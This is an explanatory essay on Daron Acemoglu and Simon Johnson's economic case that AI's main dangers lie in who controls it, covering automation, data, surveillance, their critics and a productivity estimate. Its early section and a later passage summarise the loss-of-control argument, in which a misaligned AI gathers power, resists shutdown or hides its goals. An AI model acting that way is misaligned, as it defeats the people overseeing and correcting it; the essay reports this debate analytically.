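# Acemoglu and Johnson on the Risks of AI: Power and Automation Rather Than Rogue Machines

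## The 2021 theory: how AI could do harm without escaping control

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argue that the main dangers of artificial intelligence come from the people who decide how to build it and what to use it for. They doubt that a machine escaping human control should be the top worry. In 2024 they shared the Nobel prize in economics with James A. Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity, according to Nobel Prize Outreach's *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel* (2024). The prize was not for work on AI, but they approach AI with the question behind that research, which is who holds power in a society and what restrains them.

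Acemoglu's MIT faculty profile, *Daron Acemoglu*, lists political economy, growth, technological change and inequality among his subjects. Johnson worked on finance before turning to technology. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007–08 and later wrote *13 Bankers*, with James Kwak, about Wall Street's power. In December 2025 the British government made him an "AI Ambassador", according to the MIT Stone Center's *Meet the Team*. Acemoglu and Johnson set out their shared view in the book *Power and Progress* (2023). Acemoglu had developed the formal theory earlier, alone and with co-authors other than Johnson.

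Acemoglu and Johnson oppose an argument about machines that people can no longer control. In this argument, engineers build AI systems that pursue goals and keep making them more capable until one reaches superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond any human's in nearly every field. Its goal may be wrong, either because nobody managed to write down everything that people care about or because the system learned a goal in training that only resembled the intended one. Whatever the goal is, a system can usually pursue it better with more resources and cannot pursue it after being switched off. Very different goals therefore all give a system reason to gather power and resist shutdown, an idea called instrumental convergence. In a famous example by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) retells, a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips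 as possible turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that commercial pressure from competitors makes a developer take less care, which makes an accident more likely. This argument is about possibility, since its proponents describe ways people could permanently lose control and point out that nobody has proved them impossible.

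Acemoglu and Johnson argue instead that the danger lies in who directs the technology. In 2026, Acemoglu summarized this claim in two questions for anyone who worries about misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against the goals or limits people set for them: "Which humans? Whose objectives?" The economist Joshua Gans disputes much of what Acemoglu concludes from this but accepts the premise. Gans (2026) wrote in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a human always chooses the objective in machine learning. Acemoglu is also part of the research community that studies loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI risks that includes loss of control, lists him among its contributors.

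The theory behind the rival claim is in *Harms of AI*, an essay that Acemoglu wrote alone (Acemoglu, 2021). He argued that AI was on course to do damage in three areas: the control of information, work, and democracy. He used "AI" to mean the systems of the time, which applied machine learning to very large data sets to perform narrow tasks. Every harm he describes arises when such a system does exactly what its owner wants. For example, a firm replaces workers, a platform buys data, or a government watches its opponents, and the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision.

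Acemoglu calls the essay theoretical. He wrote that there was no conclusive evidence that the costs were imminent or substantial, and in a talk that October he said that economists did not yet have enough data to settle the matter. He thought the models were worth having early because some of the harms might be hard to reverse once they became visible. A model of this kind can show that a harm follows from ordinary motives under stated conditions, and which quantities determine whether it does, but it cannot supply the values of those quantities. The catastrophe argument had much the same limitation in 2021.

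### Work: when automation lowers wages

Many economists treat higher productivity as good for workers in the end. Acemoglu's answer uses a framework that he developed with the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which producing anything requires a range of tasks, and either people or machines can do each one. In its simplest form, output is

Y = K^I × L^(1−I)

where K is capital (the machines), L is labour, and I is the share of tasks that machines do. Employers who compete for workers pay them what an extra worker adds to output, which here comes to

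wage = (1 − I) × Y/L

or labour's share of the tasks times output per worker. Automation, in which machines or software take over tasks that workers used to do, therefore pulls the wage in two directions. It raises output per worker, which Acemoglu calls the productivity effect. It also shrinks 1 − I, the displacement effect.

If I rises from 0.3 to 0.4, machines take over another tenth of all tasks and labour's share falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The wage then rises only if output per worker grows by more than 0.7/0.6 − 1, or 16.7%. That growth depends on how much better the machines are than workers at those tasks. If they do them for 5% less than workers cost, total costs fall by about 0.5%, which is far too little to raise the wage. This is so-so automation, which displaces workers while raising productivity very little. An example is the self-checkout till, which is only slightly cheaper than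 a cashier. On this account, a brilliant machine can be better for wages than a mediocre one because it makes the economy much richer.

Firms can still profit from machines that achieve so little, because they compare the cost of the machine with the wage they have to pay, and that wage can be higher than what the worker's time is worth elsewhere in the economy. Minimum wages and other imperfections of the labour market have this effect. Suppose a worker costs a firm $20 an hour and, after losing the job, could find only work worth $12 an hour. A machine that does the job for $19 an hour saves the firm $1, but society loses $7 because it spends $19 to free an hour of labour worth $12. Acemoglu adds that a job may have value beyond its wage, for the worker's family and community, which the firm also ignores.

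He gives two further reasons to expect workplaces to adopt too much of the wrong technology. First, employers who cannot see how hard people work often pay them more than other jobs would, so that workers have something to lose. Software that tracks every movement lets the employer cut that premium. If a firm spends $3 on tracking to pay $5 less in wages, it gains $2, but it produces nothing more and society is $3 worse off. Second, people often learn judgement by doing routine work, much as practice in algebra helps with harder mathematics. Handing routine tasks to AI might free people for work that needs thought, but a firm that does this to save money may make its staff worse at that work.

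Wages need not fall. Technology can also create new tasks for people, which raise labour's share just as automation lowers it, though Acemoglu complained in 2021 that AI was not heading that way. The wage calculation also holds the stock of capital fixed. If investors respond to automation by building more machines, output per worker grows further and the 16.7% is easier to reach. Acemoglu was also pessimistic partly because he thought AI did little for human productivity in most tasks. He was judging the narrow systems of 2021, so his view is of little help in assessing the far more capable ones of 2026. In the model, more capable machines make both effects larger, so working out what happens to wages requires measurement, including the historical and statistical work that Acemoglu had begun elsewhere.

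### Information: selling data about other people

When one person shares data, the data also reveal something about other people who resemble or know that person. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality, and this one is a data externality. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022), in *Too Much Data*, the published version of a model that *Harms of AI* draws on, used it to explain why people who say they care about privacy give their data away for almost nothing. Some economists have concluded from this that privacy cannot matter much to these people. Economists have also usually thought that markets supply too little data, since data that one firm collects can help many others innovate.

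The Cambridge Analytica scandal is an extreme case. Acemoglu and colleagues told a conference in 2021 that some 270,000 Facebook users downloaded a quiz app, and that through them the firm obtained useful information about roughly 50 million others. People's data can also reveal the tastes of strangers, because the favourite restaurants and television shows of a few people of a given age, job and neighbourhood predict what others in the same group like.

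An example with two users shows how the market goes wrong. Each user has a "type", a fact about them that the platform wants to predict, with a variance of 1. Each user's data show their type with some noise, also of variance 1. The two types have a correlation of 0.9. Leaked information is the amount by which the data reduce the platform's average squared error in guessing a type. The platform values each unit of leaked information at 1. User 1 values privacy at only 0.5 a unit, while User 2 values it at 3.

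If User 1 shares, the platform's error about User 1 falls from 1 to 0.5, so 0.5 units of information leak. User 1 values the loss at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and will sell the data for that amount. But the same data also cut the platform's error about User 2 by 0.9²/2 = 0.405. The platform gets 0.905 units of information for a payment of 0.25. User 2, who has sold nothing, loses 3 × 0.405 = 1.215.

| | Information | Payment | Net |
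| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Platform | +0.905 | −0.25 | +0.655 |
| User 1 | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| User 2 | −1.215 | 0 | −1.215 |
| Society | −0.56 | 0 | −0.56 |

Society loses 0.56 from a sale that both parties accepted, and it would be better off without the market for data.

User 1's sale also lowers the price User 2 would accept for her own data. Before the sale, she would have asked 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Afterwards, the platform already knows so much about her that her data would leak only another 0.22 units, and she would accept 0.67. Anyone who inferred her concern for privacy from that price would underestimate it by more than half. The platform still does not buy, because her data would add only 0.35 to what it knows about the pair.

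If both users instead value privacy at 2, twice what the information is worth to the platform, the platform buys from both. Each will sell for 0.44 as long as the other sells too, and each loses privacy worth 1.25. This result depends on the model's assumption that the platform can bring about whichever stable outcome it prefers. Refusal is also stable, because if neither user sold, neither would want to be the first to accept 0.44. The loss in the table does not depend on this assumption.

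How well the model describes real markets depends on how many people are like User 2, who values privacy more than the platform values the information. If everyone values privacy less than the platform values information, the model's market works properly, and the only complaint is that the platform keeps most of the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues cannot use the prices people accept for their data to find out, because their theory implies that those prices are misleading. Someone would have to measure the value of privacy in another way, and the theory does not provide one. As a policy, Acemoglu and colleagues briefly propose a trusted intermediary that would remove from each person's data whatever reveals something about people who have not shared theirs.

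A platform that knows a great deal about its users can also exploit their mistakes, a practice Acemoglu calls behavioural manipulation. In the model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and the user learns only slowly how good each one is. Some products are "glossy", meaning that they seem better than they are for a while, because of their appearance or because of a bias that makes people overlook later costs. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language summary, explains that the platform can tell gloss from quality when the user cannot, because it has watched many similar users go through the same disappointment.

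How the platform uses this knowledge depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, pushing a bad product earns little, so the platform does best by steering people to good ones, and AI helps the user. If it lasts, the platform can profit from a poor product for a long time, and the user ends up worse off than with a platform that knew less. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) also found that a larger number of products can make matters worse, because the platform can find more that are low in quality and high in gloss. People then consume the wrong things, so the harm is more than a transfer of money from customers to the company. The mixed result is a strength of the model because it gives researchers a condition they could check product by product and does not condemn targeted recommendations in general.

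### Democracy: cheaper surveillance and dispensable workers

Part of the political argument in *Harms of AI* is that people check a story less carefully when it agrees with what they already think. A social media company that earns money from engagement therefore has a reason to surround users with like-minded people, because checking a story and objecting to it both slow its spread. Acemoglu also suggested that gossip may displace political discussion on social media, because political discussion needs trust, which comes more easily between two people who know each other than in front of a crowd where people compete for attention.

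The essay's two models of political power address the more basic question of why rulers and owners ever share anything with the majority. In the first model, they share because they fear protest. If a successful protest would bring citizens a benefit of 0.5, and the effort and risk of taking part amount to 0.2, a government can keep them at home by conceding 0.3. If the government then acquires AI that identifies organisers and participants, raising the effort and risk to 0.4, a concession of 0.1 is enough. This effect is hard to detect because it can occur without anyone going to prison, and there may be no protest to count. Acemoglu named China and Iran as governments already using AI against opposition, and thought that democracies could follow. The prediction assumes that AI helps governments more than it helps their opponents. Cheap tools for organising protests or exposing abuses would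 have the opposite effect.

In the second model, the elite shares because it needs people to work willingly. With the same production function as before and K = L = 1, output under full cooperation is 1. Workers demand a wage of 0.8. If the elite concedes, it keeps 0.2, however many tasks machines do. If it refuses, workers withdraw their cooperation, their productivity drops from 1 to 0.05, and the elite keeps all the remaining output, 0.05^(1−I).

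When machines do 30% of the tasks, the elite would get 0.12 by refusing, which is less than the 0.2 it gets by conceding, so it concedes. When machines do 70%, refusing yields 0.41, so the elite refuses. The switch comes at about 46%. At 70%, refusing doubles the elite's income but makes the country much poorer, because total output falls from 1 to 0.41. In practice, workers might see this coming and ask for less. The elite would still be better off accepting any demand below 0.59 than refusing. Workers would then keep their jobs, but on worse terms because automation had weakened them.

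The elite's choice also depends on productivity. If the automation that brought machines to 70% of tasks also raised output by half, the elite would get 0.7 by conceding and 0.61 by refusing. It would keep conceding because it would have more to lose from a breakdown. So-so automation is again the worst kind, since it makes workers dispensable without making their cooperation more valuable. But if machines did 90% of the tasks, refusing would yield 1.11, and the elite would refuse even with output up by half.

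The argument is weakest in assuming that the elite acts as one and that workers' only leverage is their labour. Voters, courts and rival factions can force concessions from owners who no longer need workers. Acemoglu claims that working people have had two sources of power, the ballot and the workplace, and that losing one puts more strain on the other. This is a more modest claim than a forecast that democracy will end.

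### Why more competition may not help

Acemoglu thinks that AI is unusually centralised, with a few companies and one dominant vision. Yet he argued that more competition, economists' usual remedy for an overly powerful company, may not be enough on its own to limit AI's harms and can make some of them worse. He argued that limiting them would take regulation and a deliberate effort to redirect research.

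In the data model, competition between platforms can help or hurt, depending on what users value. If User 2 can move to a rival platform that never sees User 1's data, the leak stops, and society gains 0.25 from User 1's sale instead of losing 0.56. But if both users value privacy at only 0.5, sharing is good for society. A single platform also learns about each user from the other's data, and the total benefit is 0.63. If the users are split between two platforms, the benefit drops to 0.50, because neither company can combine what the two of them reveal. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that competition does not cure the low prices and excessive sharing.

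A different problem arises in ordinary shopping when one of two firms has much better data about its customers. That firm can fit its products to them and charge them more. The other firm cannot match the offer, so it cannot keep its rival's prices down. It may even raise its own prices because its rival now charges more.

The problem in the $20 example was the gap between the wage and the value of the worker's time. More employers facing the same wage floor would not change that gap, and a firm with thin margins has even more reason to buy the $19 machine. Social media companies competing for attention have the same incentive to maximise engagement as a single large one, perhaps a stronger one. Breaking up an AI company would do little to help the citizens in the protest model if their government could buy the same surveillance tools from its successors.

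## Power and Progress, 2023: who decides what technology is for

Acemoglu's 2021 models explain what happens to workers and citizens once a technology is in use. In *Power and Progress*, published in May 2023, he and Johnson ask why a society develops one kind of technology rather than another in the first place. They argue that a small number of influential people usually decide, and that everyone else may wait generations for a share of the benefits. They work through a thousand years of history before they reach AI.

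Acemoglu and Johnson do not oppose technology. "We are greatly better off than our ancestors," they write in a passage quoted in MIT News' *An AI challenge only humans can solve* (2023), and they give science much of the credit. But they object to the idea that the improvement was automatic.

### The productivity bandwagon

Acemoglu and Johnson call that idea the productivity bandwagon. New technology makes businesses more productive, so they want to produce more and need more workers. When many businesses hire at once, they bid up wages. Acemoglu and Johnson think this happens only when two conditions hold, but a hostile review in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, treats it as their main theory of wages.

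The technology has to raise the value of additional labour, which can fall even when output per worker rises. Suppose 100 people in a factory make 1,000 shirts a day, and new machines let 10 people make the same number. Output per worker rises tenfold, but an eleventh person working with the same machines would add nothing. The factory can expand by buying more machines, but it would have to sell ten times as many shirts before it employed 100 people again.

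Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, made cotton far more profitable in the American South and so made the labour of enslaved people more valuable. The technology therefore met the first condition, but owners kept the profits because enslaved people could neither leave nor bargain.

Paul Seabright, an economist at the Toulouse School of Economics, reviewed the book for the TLS (2023) and found it inconsistent about what raises wages. Acemoglu and Johnson write that technological change is never enough by itself, yet forty pages later they credit the technologies of the 1950s and 1960s for how well workers did in those decades. The two statements are compatible if higher wages require both the right technology and something else. But a theory with two conditions is hard to test against history, because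 its defenders can blame any bad period on whichever condition seems to have failed.

### How a few people's vision prevails

Acemoglu and Johnson argue that which technology gets built depends on who can persuade others. People listen to those with money and status, whose view of what technology is for spreads until it seems like common sense. Success also makes these people more confident. Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French developer of the Suez Canal, later led a disastrous attempt to build a canal in Panama. Acemoglu and Johnson see the same pattern today in "an influential shared vision among the most powerful technology leaders", which centres on automation, surveillance and mass data collection.

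The economics blogger Noah Smith, in *Book review*, objects that Acemoglu and Johnson define power too broadly. If power is the ability to achieve one's objectives, he argues, then anyone who gets what they want had power, and calling it power explains nothing. He also sees no sense in grouping a persuasive article with slavery, especially since Acemoglu and Johnson admit that luck has a lot to do with which ideas catch on.

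This objection does not refute Acemoglu and Johnson's narrower claim that companies have real choices about technology and choose differently when workers have more say. They dispute the common business claim that competition forces companies to automate. They argue that companies in countries with stronger labour institutions have made different choices and, as far as anyone can tell, still compete in world markets. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Gans finds this argument compelling and accepts the narrower claim, although he rejects their conclusions about AI.

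### Three periods of history

Between 1100 and 1300, better farming and building methods made England richer, and the country built great cathedrals, but peasants had no net gain in wealth. Life expectancy stayed at around 25 years, as MIT News reports, and many people were chronically malnourished. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to power. The king's courts upheld the rule that tied peasants to a lord, and monasteries had local monopolies over mills, so a peasant who grew more grain could not take it to a cheaper miller.

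Seabright answers that peasants' real wages in western Europe rose substantially after the Black Death and fell again more than a century later, as the population recovered. The plague reached England in 1348, so this does not contradict the figures for 1100 to 1300. But it suggests a rival explanation for them, since the population was also growing in those centuries, and wages are low when workers are plentiful, whatever their lords are like.

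The British industrial revolution is Acemoglu and Johnson's main warning for the age of AI. They say that most people's real incomes stagnated during its early decades, when spinning and weaving machines replaced skilled workers, and Johnson says workers struggled for a hundred years before they got any part of the gains. Handloom weavers fared much worse than most. In Jacobin's *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers’ Interests Is Heresy* (2026), the economist and former Spanish minister Alberto Garzón cites a 2024 paper by Acemoglu and Johnson that puts the fall in the weavers' real wages at 25% or more. The weavers had no growing trade to move into. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, had shared his colleagues' optimism about machinery, but in 1821 he added a chapter to his *Principles* conceding that it often harmed workers. Acemoglu and Johnson think he changed his mind because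 his seat in Parliament had let him see what was happening in the cotton industry.

Critics dispute the cause of the stagnation more than the stagnation itself. Smith quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimates that real wages rose by about 12% between 1770 and 1820 while output per worker rose by about 16%. Wages grew slowly, but they would have been only about 4% higher in 1820 if they had kept up with output. Crafts also finds that profits grew from 17.2% of national output in 1770 to 31.3% in 1860, mainly at the expense of landowners, while labour's share changed little. So-so automation would produce slow growth in both productivity and wages. The steady labour share is harder to reconcile with the theory, because machines that displace workers on a large scale ought to reduce it.

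In the three decades after 1945 the American economy grew fast and the gains spread widely. Acemoglu and Johnson think both conditions for shared gains held. Electricity had let engineers reorganise factories, which created work for managers and clerks as well as new manual jobs such as welding, and unions bargained for training so that their members could run the new machinery. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), estimated that automation reduced the demand for labour by about 0.5% a year between 1947 and 1987 and that new tasks added back almost exactly as much. In the following thirty years automation reduced it by about 0.7% a year and new tasks restored only half of that. They inferred these effects from changes in labour's share in each industry, after allowing for other influences, rather than by counting tasks, so the estimates depend on their theory of what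 moves that share.

Smith complains that Acemoglu and Johnson reason this way throughout the book. When wages rise, they say that the technology of the day created tasks, and when wages stall, they say it automated them. They praise the telegraph for creating work and blame modern communications for sending it abroad. City Journal's reviewer makes the same point about textiles and railways. Cheap cloth also needed merchants, dockers and mechanics, so it is not obvious why only the railways count as a technology that created jobs.

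Smith's best counterexample is modern Asia. China and Bangladesh industrialised with later versions of the British textile machines, and wages in China rose sharply while incomes in Bangladesh have tripled since 1990. This is a problem for the view that the machines were the wrong kind, but it fits fairly well with Acemoglu and Johnson's more general view that the same technology can have very different results in different societies.

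One long period in which output rose and ordinary people gained nothing would be enough to refute the belief that they always share in the gains automatically, and medieval England comes close to that. But law, population, trade, unions and the pace of invention all differed between the three periods, so we can't isolate the effect of any one of them, such as unions in the 1950s. The history also doesn't show whether AI will mostly replace workers or mostly help them.

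### Robots and wages

Acemoglu and Restrepo had more direct evidence from recent decades. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they compared US local labour markets between 1990 and 2007, looking at how many jobs each had in industries where robots were advancing quickly. To separate the effect of robots from that of America's own economic troubles, they measured the technology's advance by how fast the same industries in Europe were installing robots. They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42%.

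*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022) compared the wages of about 500 groups of workers, defined by characteristics such as education, age and sex, from 1980 to 2016. Groups that had done routine jobs in fast-automating industries fell behind the others, and this relative decline accounted for between 50% and 70% of the change in the American wage structure. Because the result concerns relative wages, it doesn't show whether automation made workers as a whole poorer.

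Later studies have made the robot result much less secure. Smith lists several that found companies in Canada, Spain and Japan employed more people after adopting robots. The 2020 paper, however, studied local areas, not companies as Smith describes it. A company with robots may grow by taking customers from a rival that then lays people off, and a study of local areas can pick up both effects. This does not defend the 2020 result against a 2018 paper by Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann, which Smith also cites. They too studied local labour markets, measuring automation by patents, and found that it generally increased employment.

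Acemoglu and Johnson also blame digital technology in general for the end of shared prosperity, but the robot paper provides little support for this claim. Smith points out that Acemoglu and Restrepo found either no effect or a positive one from companies' overall investment in information technology. In 2022, Acemoglu and three co-authors reported that they could find no relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its employment or wages, so when *Power and Progress* appeared, the economic case against AI was still an extrapolation from other machines.

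### One supply of data, several uses

Data collection connects the economic argument to the political one. Acemoglu had described the motives of advertising-funded platforms, employers and governments separately in 2021, but all three use much the same techniques to watch people. Acemoglu and Johnson write that a company might develop software that picks out faces in a crowd, either to sell people things or to keep them away from protests. In their view, engineers know best how to build such software, but society should have a say in whether they do. The people who profit also gain political influence, which makes a change of direction less likely.

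Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested part of this in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They matched more than 9,000 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost 3 million government contracts. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest in their areas. To test whether the purchases worked, the economists used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually favours protest led to less protest in places that had already bought a lot of the technology.

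This study is the closest thing to a test of Acemoglu's 2021 protest model, and its results fit the model. It also found that companies with government contracts produced about 49% more software over the next two years, some of it for commercial customers. Government spending on political control therefore helped fund innovation, contrary to the belief that repression must hold back a country's technology. The evidence comes from one country where the state was already strong, and it is little guide to whether elected governments would buy the same systems for the same purpose.

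### What Acemoglu and Johnson would do

Acemoglu and Johnson want engineers to aim for "machine usefulness". In later work they call the goal pro-worker AI, meaning AI that makes workers more capable or gives them new tasks. One of their examples is a tool that would let home health-care workers do more for their patients. Another, from an essay Acemoglu published in July 2026, is a tool that would warn teachers where a pupil is likely to struggle.

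Acemoglu and Johnson also propose tax reform, because they think the American tax system favours machines over people. Suppose that a job costs $20 an hour before tax whether a person or a machine does it, and that the government taxes wages at 25% and machinery at 5%. The person costs the firm $25 and the machine $21. The firm would still prefer the machine if it cost $23.80 before tax, 19% more than the worker. Equal rates would remove this advantage without requiring officials to decide which machines are good.

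Acemoglu and Johnson propose taxing digital advertising, so that platforms earn less from holding people's attention, and repealing Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. They also take up the technologist Jaron Lanier's idea that people should own their data and be able to charge for it.

Later in 2023, Acemoglu, Johnson and David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, turned this into a programme for pro-worker AI. According to a commentary reprinted in the Dhaka Courier, the programme added limits on intrusive monitoring at work, a stronger voice for workers, AI expertise inside government, and public money for technologies that complement people, starting with education and health care. A second programme, in 2026, added antitrust enforcement and intellectual-property rights for workers over their expertise. Acemoglu's July essay, published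 in Chinese by Huxiu as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), proposes four measures: equal taxes on labour and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, the advertising tax, and markets in which experts can sell high-quality data. *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To* (Acemoglu, 2026), published the same month, makes the general case again for a wider audience.

The data market has a problem that is clear from Acemoglu's own privacy model. A radiologist who sells a record of her diagnoses may help train a system that competes with all other radiologists, who receive nothing. Owning their own data would not protect them, because the buyer does not need it. An organization would have to bargain for the whole profession.

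### Can anyone tell in advance which inventions will help workers?

Smith thinks the project fails on this question. Acemoglu and Johnson concede that taxes on automation are not practical at present, because it is too hard to tell automation from other uses of digital technology. They suggest subsidising technologies that raise labour's share of income. Smith replies that nobody knows what an invention will do to that share before it exists, and that experts have a poor record of guessing. Some leading figures in AI expected it to replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists rose. He also found no case in the book of a union or a government getting a company to develop a different technology for the sake of workers.

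Seabright is also doubtful, because almost every technology helps some groups of workers and replaces others. Gans argues instead that adopting AI is so disruptive that companies do it only when the gain is large, so there should be less so-so automation than Acemoglu and Johnson fear. He cites programmers who became up to 50% more productive with an AI assistant. He also sees no evidence that employers dismiss valuable staff out of short-sightedness, and cites the radiologists whom Acemoglu and Johnson themselves discuss.

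I would be a mistake to apply the forecasting objection to every proposal alike.

Smith's objection is strongest against subsidies for particular inventions, because someone has to predict which ones to support. Equal tax rates and giving workers a say when their employer brings in a new system require no such prediction. Smith's alternatives are stronger collective bargaining, seats for workers on company boards, and wage subsidies paid for by a tax on income from capital. These would reward any company that found a profitable way to employ people, whatever technology it used, and they are close to the less ambitious half of Acemoglu and Johnson's proposals.

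In a 2026 paper, Acemoglu, Autor, Keelan Beirne and Andrew Scott find that places with lower birth rates had faster wage growth. They argue that a shortage of young workers pushed companies to develop labour-saving technology. Smith thinks this contradicts Acemoglu's warnings that automation pushes wages down. The task model allows for both, because a machine that replaces scarce and expensive workers saves more than one that replaces cheap ones. If the finding is right, it supports the claim that economic conditions can steer invention. But it also weakens the case for the tax proposal, since making labour cheaper would discourage the technology that seems to have raised wages. Smith doubts the finding, and notes that the country-level result is no longer statistically significant once the economists control for factors such as education and urbanisation.

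City Journal's reviewer objects that Acemoglu and Johnson distrust governments that use AI to control people, yet would give governments more money and discretion. The reviewer would rather have many competing agendas than one that society has agreed on. Acemoglu and Johnson partly meet this preference by asking for public support for a variety of research directions. In the exchange that Gans collected in October 2026, Acemoglu still argued that if AI matters even half as much as people say, democratic institutions must decide its direction, and that leaving it to experts could be dangerous.

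### The quarrel with The Economist

On 17 August 2026 *The Economist* ran an article about Acemoglu headlined "The world's most influential economist is oddly unconvincing". Much of it was about his research on institutions, including the patchy data on settlers' deaths in a 2001 paper with Johnson and Robinson. Mindel (2026), in *Extraordinary Machine*, sided with Acemoglu but had often criticized the data herself. That criticism has no bearing on AI. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique ‘hit piece’*, the magazine also attacked *Power and Progress* for linking the cotton gin to slavery, and quoted an unnamed economist who accused Acemoglu of using his models to promote populist policies that had already failed.

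Acemoglu called the article a hit piece. The Economist printed his reply, and Yıldız (2026), in *Daron Acemoğlu'ndan The Economist'e sert yanıt*, quotes him as saying that if this was the best it could do against 33 years of work, it was the criticism that was unconvincing. Smith, whom the article had quoted, thought its criticisms were usually justified but did not discredit Acemoglu, since most leading economists have some shaky results.

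The magazine complained that pro-worker AI is an attractive but obvious idea. The economist Ibrahim Ozturk answers this well in *The Economist versus Acemoglu* by asking why taxes and corporate incentives so often favour automation if the idea is so obvious. Other defenders questioned the magazine's motives. The commentary in the Dhaka Courier points out that the chief executive of the magazine's largest shareholder sits on the board of Meta, though it stops short of saying that AI companies directed the criticism. Garzón argues in Jacobin that the magazine's real objection was to Acemoglu's proposal to strengthen the working class. Neither argument helps settle whether Acemoglu's proposals would work, and Garzón, writing for a socialist magazine, shares Smith's complaint that they are too vague.

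## 2021 to summer 2026: the case against putting superintelligence first

Acemoglu's models and the history in *Power and Progress* give reasons to fear the people who control AI, but not to stop worrying about a superintelligent machine, since both dangers could be real. Acemoglu has argued separately, and mostly without Johnson, that superintelligence gets too much attention.

Acemoglu began with a July 2021 article in the Washington Post, *The AI we should fear is already here* (Acemoglu, 2021). He told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and to look at what AI was already doing to jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate. He wrote that nearly all progress had come in narrow tasks and that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning.

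Acemoglu was more cautious in *Harms of AI*, which he circulated later that year. He left "misaligned" superintelligence out of his main list of concerns and promised only a brief mention near the end. His reasons were that he was short of space and that the subject was further from his expertise, neither of which implies that the danger is small.

In 2023 *Power and Progress* contrasted useful machines with attempts to imitate general intelligence. In August 2024 Acemoglu published *The AI Safety Debate Is All Wrong*. In 2026, in *Nature* and elsewhere, he asked people to stop talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive or economically valuable tasks.

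These writings contain four claims: AGI is not near; people who discuss it treat machines as if they were persons; talk of AGI attracts investment and lets technology leaders escape too much responsibility; and the public should pay attention to whoever controls AI. Someone could easily accept the last claim and reject the other three.

### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to the Washington Post article within days in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He complained that the article contained no argument against the danger of superintelligence and that Acemoglu had shown, at most, that AI was already doing harm. He compared Acemoglu's reasoning to saying that climate change cannot cause famine in 2100 because it is causing wildfires today.

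Alexander also doubted the present harm. Acemoglu had written that firms that increased their use of AI by 1% cut hiring by about 1%. Alexander pointed out that this figure came from an early version of the 2022 study in which Acemoglu and three co-authors found no effect across whole occupations, and that the cuts in hiring were in jobs outside AI. This was awkward for an article that asked readers to set aside a speculative danger in favour of a visible one.

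Alexander is right about the logic. The best reply is that Acemoglu was writing about priorities, and that legislators, journalists and researchers have limited time. If focusing on superintelligence takes time away from addressing surveillance, one can object to that focus without proving that superintelligence is impossible. Talk about the future also affects what companies build and investors fund, so it can do harm even if the prediction is right.

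But this reply works only if one concern crowds out the other, and Acemoglu offered no evidence that it does. Alexander gave a reason to expect the opposite. Research into how an AI system reaches its decisions could help a court understand a parole algorithm now and help engineers later find out whether a more powerful system is hiding its goals. The reply also depends on some version of the claim that AGI is not near, because how much attention the remote danger deserves depends partly on how remote it is.

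### How Acemoglu got 0.66%

Acemoglu has put numbers on part of that claim. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result by which a fall in the cost of one activity raises economy-wide productivity by roughly the percentage saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, economy-wide productivity rises by about 0.1%.

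Acemoglu's calculation for AI assumes that it can affect about 19.9% of the economy's tasks and that companies will find it profitable to use for 23% of those within ten years. It also assumes that using AI cuts the cost of those tasks by 14.4% on average.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

That is the gain over the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. The first two numbers multiply to 4.6%, the source of Acemoglu's frequent remark that AI will take over about 5% of tasks. He then lowered his estimate of the ten-year gain to under 0.53%, because the early studies of AI at work looked at tasks that are easy to learn. Much of the economy consists of harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and there is no clear measure of success for a machine to learn from.

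The inputs come from other people's research, which MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) describes. The first is from a 2023 study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. MIT gives the average saving on labour as 27%. Labour accounts for only a little over half of costs, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%.

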